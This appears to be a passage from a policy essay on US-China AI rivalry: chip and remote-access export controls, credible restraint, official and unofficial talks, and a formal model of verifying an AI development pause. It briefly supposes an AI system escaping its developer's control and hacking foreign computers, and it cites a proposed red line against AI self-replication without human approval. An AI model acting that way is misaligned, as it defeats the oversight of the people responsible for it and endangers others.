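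In October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's October report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* says the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps. One of the ministry's stated aims is to prevent misuse, an interest the United States shares. But the draft also gives Beijing something to trade, and it includes no request for a matching American limit.

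The November rule moved American policy in the other direction. Chinese companies had been able to use foreign data centres to rent chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or roughly 570 chips at the January rule's performance limit. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, data centres that share work as a single network count together towards this threshold. The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and threatens penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

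American officials could present the restriction on remote access as enforcement of a limit that China already knew about. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, report that BIS issued guidance in May saying that foreign units of Chinese companies needed licences to receive advanced chips. If a Chinese company cannot have the chips shipped to its Malaysian office, it makes little sense to let it rent them nearby. But China's commerce ministry says the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatens countermeasures if Washington persists (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

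The rule's timing suggests a domestic political motive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, during a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, also describes pressure from Congress and a dispute in which Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Lutnick was showing restraint, but China could not see it and so had no reason to reciprocate.

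The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations says it was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. A rival trying to infer American intentions would have had to know which department was prevailing on export controls.

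It would also have had to reconcile two decisions made within days of each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American half of the Busan truce, but only from November 9 to January 10, 2027. The remote-access rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Short extensions weaken tacit bargaining because each side has less future cooperation to lose by breaking the truce.

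### Do the controls buy time or waste it?

Supporters of denial can use Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead lets the United States slow down for safety. The controls seem to have had some effect. Even Chatham House, which opposes relying on them, accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power.

But a country with room to slow down may still have no reason to. Suppose the payoffs are those of the worked example in the first section, with a 10% chance of disaster if either country or both race, and that controls reduce what China gains by racing alone from 4 to 3.2. China would then do better by pacing if the United States paced (3 against 2.88). But the American payoffs would not change, so the United States would still race, and China's best reply would still be to race (1.8 against 0.9). China would pace while the United States raced only if the controls more than halved the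 value to China of racing when both countries race. Denial would then have succeeded, but the United States would be racing alone, which in this example it prefers to mutual pacing. A clear leader might still pause if it feared disaster more, and its lead would then help, but controls on China do not create that fear.

Critics say the lead is also eroding. Chatham House points to smuggling and to more efficient methods, such as those that let the Chinese company DeepSeek build a competitive model cheaply. CSIS argues that the controls united Chinese companies and officials who had been less committed to replacing American technology. Its clearest example is chip-design software, which Washington restricted for only a few weeks in 2025. Beijing moved funding to local suppliers and kept up the effort after the restriction ended. China wanted technological independence long before 2022, so it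 is hard to say how much the controls added. If Bessent is right that Chinese chips are many years behind, denial may still work for some time, even though it makes China more determined to overcome the controls.

CSIS's case against using controls as leverage is stronger. US officials defended chip controls as essential to national security, then traded some of them for rare earths. Allies now have reason to fear that Washington will trade away a control after they have accepted losses to join it. China may also learn that retaliation works. It imposed export controls on Japan in January 2026, and its rare-earth shipments there fell by 78% in the first two months. CSIS wants Washington and Beijing to negotiate rules for export controls, such as standards for adding companies to lists and for checking who uses the goods. Such rules would make the limits clearer to both sides.

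### Chips for safety

Washington could try to negotiate a "chips for safety" deal, in which it would let China have better chips in exchange for particular safety measures instead of rare earths. The June 2025 settlement shows that access to chips can be part of a bargain, and this deal would at least connect the controls to how China develops AI.

The exchange would be lopsided, though, because China could keep the chips after dropping the safety measures, and more chips would help it develop AI faster. American officials would also find it hard to check whether Chinese laboratories were complying. If testing a model protects Chinese cities from an accident, Beijing already has a reason to do it, and an offer of chips gives it a reason to delay testing until it receives them. China has shown little interest in the H200, so the United States may have to offer a better chip, which would give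 away more of the American lead.

Renting computing power would suit a deal better than selling chips, since Washington could cut off access if China broke its promise. The November rule makes this possible by allowing BIS to review licence applications for large-scale remote access case by case. But the dangers listed in the rule are weapons, spying, cyberattacks and disinformation, and a Chinese laboratory could not reduce those by testing its models more carefully.

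### Can the leading country promise restraint?

China also needs a reason to believe American promises. If Beijing expects the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to destroy the Chinese state, it may attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how Washington could credibly commit not to destroy the Chinese state, even if it had the power. The paper considers four kinds of costly signal, meaning actions that convey a state's intentions because of what it gives up or risks by taking them.

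| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Vowing in public to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some or all of the cost by keeping its promise | Giving assets to a third party to hold |

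All of these face two obstacles. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a loss that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions may change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

Sunk and instalment costs are weak signals of restraint because an aggressive government would also accept them. It wants to avoid an early attack even more than a restrained government does, because it hopes to dominate later. Tying hands works better in principle, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a dominant United States.

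Reducible costs avoid that dependence on public opinion. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest see three difficulties: deciding when Washington should get its assets back, making the stake large enough, and stopping a very powerful United States from taking the assets by force. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination difficult or impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody knows how to make such refusals reliable, and Beijing would have to be sure that no secret system existed.

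The task is easier if Beijing is uncertain. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 30% chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 6%. Halving only the last probability lowers the combined risk to 3%, which might be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest therefore see some value in modest steps, such as regular diplomacy, giving Congress more say over first strikes, and writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

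Chip controls do not provide this kind of reassurance. They cost American companies sales, but an aggressive government would accept that cost to keep its rival weak. The type shift problem has also already appeared, since the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025 and the Trump administration abandoned it four months later. A president who promises restraint therefore has to persuade Beijing that the next president will keep the promise.

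Downs and colleagues quote an older promise that was more specific. After a conference in London agreed that Belgium would be neutral, the British foreign minister, Lord Palmerston, wrote that France should see the agreement as proof of peaceful intentions. Britain and the northern powers had pledged not to use Belgium's border fortresses as "points of attack upon her territory". This was only a written promise not to use one route of attack, so France still had to trust the other powers to respect Belgian neutrality. A promise by the leader in AI would be easier to believe if the leader gave up something it could use against its rival, and did so while the rival could still respond to cheating.

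## What have unofficial and official talks achieved?

Through talks, the US and Chinese governments can ask about each other's intentions directly instead of inferring them from export controls and retaliation. Track I talks are between governments, Track II talks are between unofficial experts such as academics and former officials, and Track 1.5 talks include both officials and unofficial experts.

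### What unofficial talks can do

A government that proposes a limit on AI reveals what it fears and what it might give up, and its rival may treat the offer as a starting point for further demands. A retired official can propose the same limit without committing the government, which can disown the idea if it is badly received. Experts can also explain what each side fears and look for limits both governments might accept.

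How much talks help depends on the game. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, assurances about intentions change nothing. In its stag hunt, talks might give each country a reason to expect restraint from the other. But a country that planned to race would also want its rival to pace, because its payoff is 2.4 if the rival paces and 1.2 if the rival races. So it would give the same assurances as a country that planned to pace.

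Experts may do more good by discussing the risks of AI. Evidence that makes an optimistic government take disaster more seriously can change its incentives, if the government can check the evidence for itself and doesn't suspect its rival of exaggerating.

The Brookings Institution, a think-tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial (Track II) dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Two American participants who once worked in government, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). A central concern is that AI could draw the two countries into a war neither intended. They also described a shared fear that terrorists or criminals could use AI for hacking or to make biological weapons. The main obstacle has been the wider political relationship. Hass said some meetings seem to achieve nothing before progress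 comes suddenly.

Edelman made modest claims for the dialogue. He said officials have no time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies, so outsiders can do that work and governments can use or ignore the results. Neither Edelman nor Hass named an agreement that came out of the dialogue.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. They met at Ditchley Park in England in 2023, and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Chinese signatories of the dialogues' statements on "red lines" include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua. The Beijing statement proposed, among other limits, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. That limit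 is a better candidate for a focal point than a promise to develop AI "more slowly", because it marks a difference in kind rather than degree. Outsiders would still find it hard to tell whether a laboratory was keeping to it.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reported on the ChinaTalk site in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Company researchers take part in some Track II work. One guest with Track II experience on Tsinghua CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) was from Alibaba's research institute.

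### Did the experts influence the governments?

The unofficial and official talks overlap most clearly in their subjects. In May 2026, just before the presidents met in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who represents the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue, called for a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Concordia AI's newsletter summarised the proposal in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Four months later, the governments agreed to set up such a channel. American officials also took up the danger from non-state actors, which the experts had discussed.

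The similarity between Track II proposals and official steps is weak evidence of influence. A hotline is an obvious idea for two nuclear powers, since Washington and Moscow had one in the Cold War, and both governments had reason to worry about terrorists without the dialogues. Deniability also makes influence hard to trace, because officials who borrow an idea from a Track II meeting have no reason to admit it. The dialogues probably gave both governments detailed proposals and some people who knew each other, but it is unknown whether the official steps would have happened without them.

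### The official record

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department's technology envoy led the American delegation, while the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. Asia Society adds that generalists ran the channel, which ended with the change of administration in Washington.

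In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this pledge. The pledge did come after the dialogue, but the meeting went so poorly that it may have contributed little. Each country also had its own reasons to keep a human in charge of its nuclear weapons, so both gave up little by making the pledge. It was valuable because it reassured each government about the other.

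Official talks then stopped until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the US at first issued no matching statement. Bessent, who focused on non-state actors, expected talks within four to eight weeks. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, hinted at a broader agenda, saying that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

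The presidents went further in Washington in September. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American statement and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese statement used "AI". Separately, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

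The last step came in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne carried the remarks). This would cover far more than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. Bessent spoke first of "any" military decision and then only of major actions. A human could also be "involved" either by choosing a target or by approving a long list of targets a machine had chosen.

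China's published account differs. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It presented this as Xi's own view and reported no agreement about military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, but Beijing has not publicly made the commitment that Bessent described.

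### What works in practice

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On October 8, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department responsible, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention a separate round. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would discuss superintelligence there, so the governments may count those conversations as the promised dialogue.

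The incident channel was also unfinished. On November 10, Bessent said the two countries "are establishing" it (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). By November 28, neither government had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Even a finished channel may not help. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and broke into foreign computers, a government that reported the incident early might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would also be admitting a failure. Without an agreed threshold, officials can always wait for more facts.

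Governments can refuse to talk. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel warns that the same could happen in an AI incident. China has also suspended talks to punish the United States. It halted several military and climate dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

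### Containment, secrets and delay

Some Chinese critics suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. Kimmel cites a recent article in Chinese state media that accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a blockade. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see a deal to pause development as covert containment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports cooperation, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules and reviews that the United States alone defines. Cai wants each side to share incident reports and methods of testing models with the other.

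American officials have the opposite worry, because when Chinese researchers say they cannot assess a model's safety properly without access to it, this can sound like a request for American technology. Both suspicions are reasonable, because a safety rule or test can have these effects whatever its proposers intended.

Neither government is well equipped to settle such questions. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both countries. The US government's main model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because of an earlier job at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Its nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network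 that does no testing itself, though some of its member institutions do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make its participation awkward.

Technical exchanges could build on some existing work in both countries. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, and China's official AI safety framework lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Asia Society therefore thinks these weapons may be the easiest subject for early exchanges. But American officials would find the classified tests the hardest to share.

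Talks can also substitute for action. Both governments may want something friendly to announce, or hope to delay binding rules while appearing responsible. Kimmel gives the example of the 2015 agreement that neither government would knowingly support commercial cyber-theft. The agreement did not last, and nobody could enforce it because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The two countries may also use the same words for different things. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", the phrase can mean protecting users or protecting the state from foreign technology.

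Kimmel replies that the governments can leave export controls to trade talks, accept that they will never agree about censorship, and work on the dangers that threaten both. Edelman similarly says the Brookings dialogue rests on "mutual interest", not trust. Xiao thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and recommends narrow work, such as comparing safety tests and rehearsing responses to incidents. If an American laboratory finds a way to stop its models from helping terrorists make a virus, Americans are safer when Chinese laboratories use it too. No one needs to trust China to see this benefit, but the method must not reveal how to make the virus.

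In a small survey of where such work might succeed, Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people from Track II and AI safety work, to rate 12 possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive official dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, the leading topics included weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors. The respondents came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, and no Chinese officials took part, so the survey provides little evidence of what Beijing would accept.

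### What a stronger agreement would need

Mutual interest is enough to support exchanges that make both countries safer. An agreement to pause AI development is harder, because each country would gain by cheating if the other kept its word. The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It would have the United States and China pause development in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

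In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a formal model to study how long such a pause could last. In the model, one country leads the other by six months, and both stop improving their systems but continue safety research. The danger is a breakout, in which one country secretly returns to full-speed development. A follower that broke out at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because it learns mostly from the leader's advances at first, and has less left to learn from them as it gets closer.

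Gan builds on Fudenberg and Koh's point about secrecy, arguing that the same delay in detecting a cheat becomes more dangerous the longer a pause lasts, because computing power keeps growing. In an example where computing power doubles every six months, a follower that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up, even though neither country's visible capability has changed.

Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and its rival doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so restraint needs enforcement. If inspectors catch a violation in time, the other country resumes racing and both get 1. The threat to resume is credible because the other country would get only 0.6 by waiting.

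If p is the chance that cheating goes undetected for long enough, cheating is worth 3.2p + 1 × (1 − p), which is no better than complying if p is at most 68%. Inspectors therefore need at least a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, and they must work faster if the catch-up time is shorter. But neither country will accept monitoring whose burden exceeds the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed (per month) | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
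|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1. Complying is worth less than that after month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8. After that, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

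These numbers are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and says that no evidence guides the values behind them. The model's other inputs come from a scenario with far higher risks, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With those risks, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race is so dangerous that the leader would not restart it, so the threat to restart does not deter anyone. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so good inspections make a pause possible but do not guarantee it.

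The direction of the effects is more useful than the dates. If a government takes two months to respond to a violation, cooperation ends in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9, so confused lines of authority in Washington and Beijing directly threaten an agreement. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, extends cooperation to month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for the agreement to start at the basic monitoring cost. A "chips for safety" deal would therefore make a later pause harder to police.

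Gan's test is also lenient. With monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating, a breakout would still have a 68% chance of success. If both countries spent all they were willing to at the start of the pause, the chance would still be about 51%. A government that feared for its survival would hardly accept those odds.

Inspection has another drawback, which Gan leaves out of the model. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also learns where it is, how it is defended and perhaps what it is for, all of which would help an enemy attack it. If either country thought this exposure doubled the cost of monitoring, it would refuse the pause in Gan's example from the first day.
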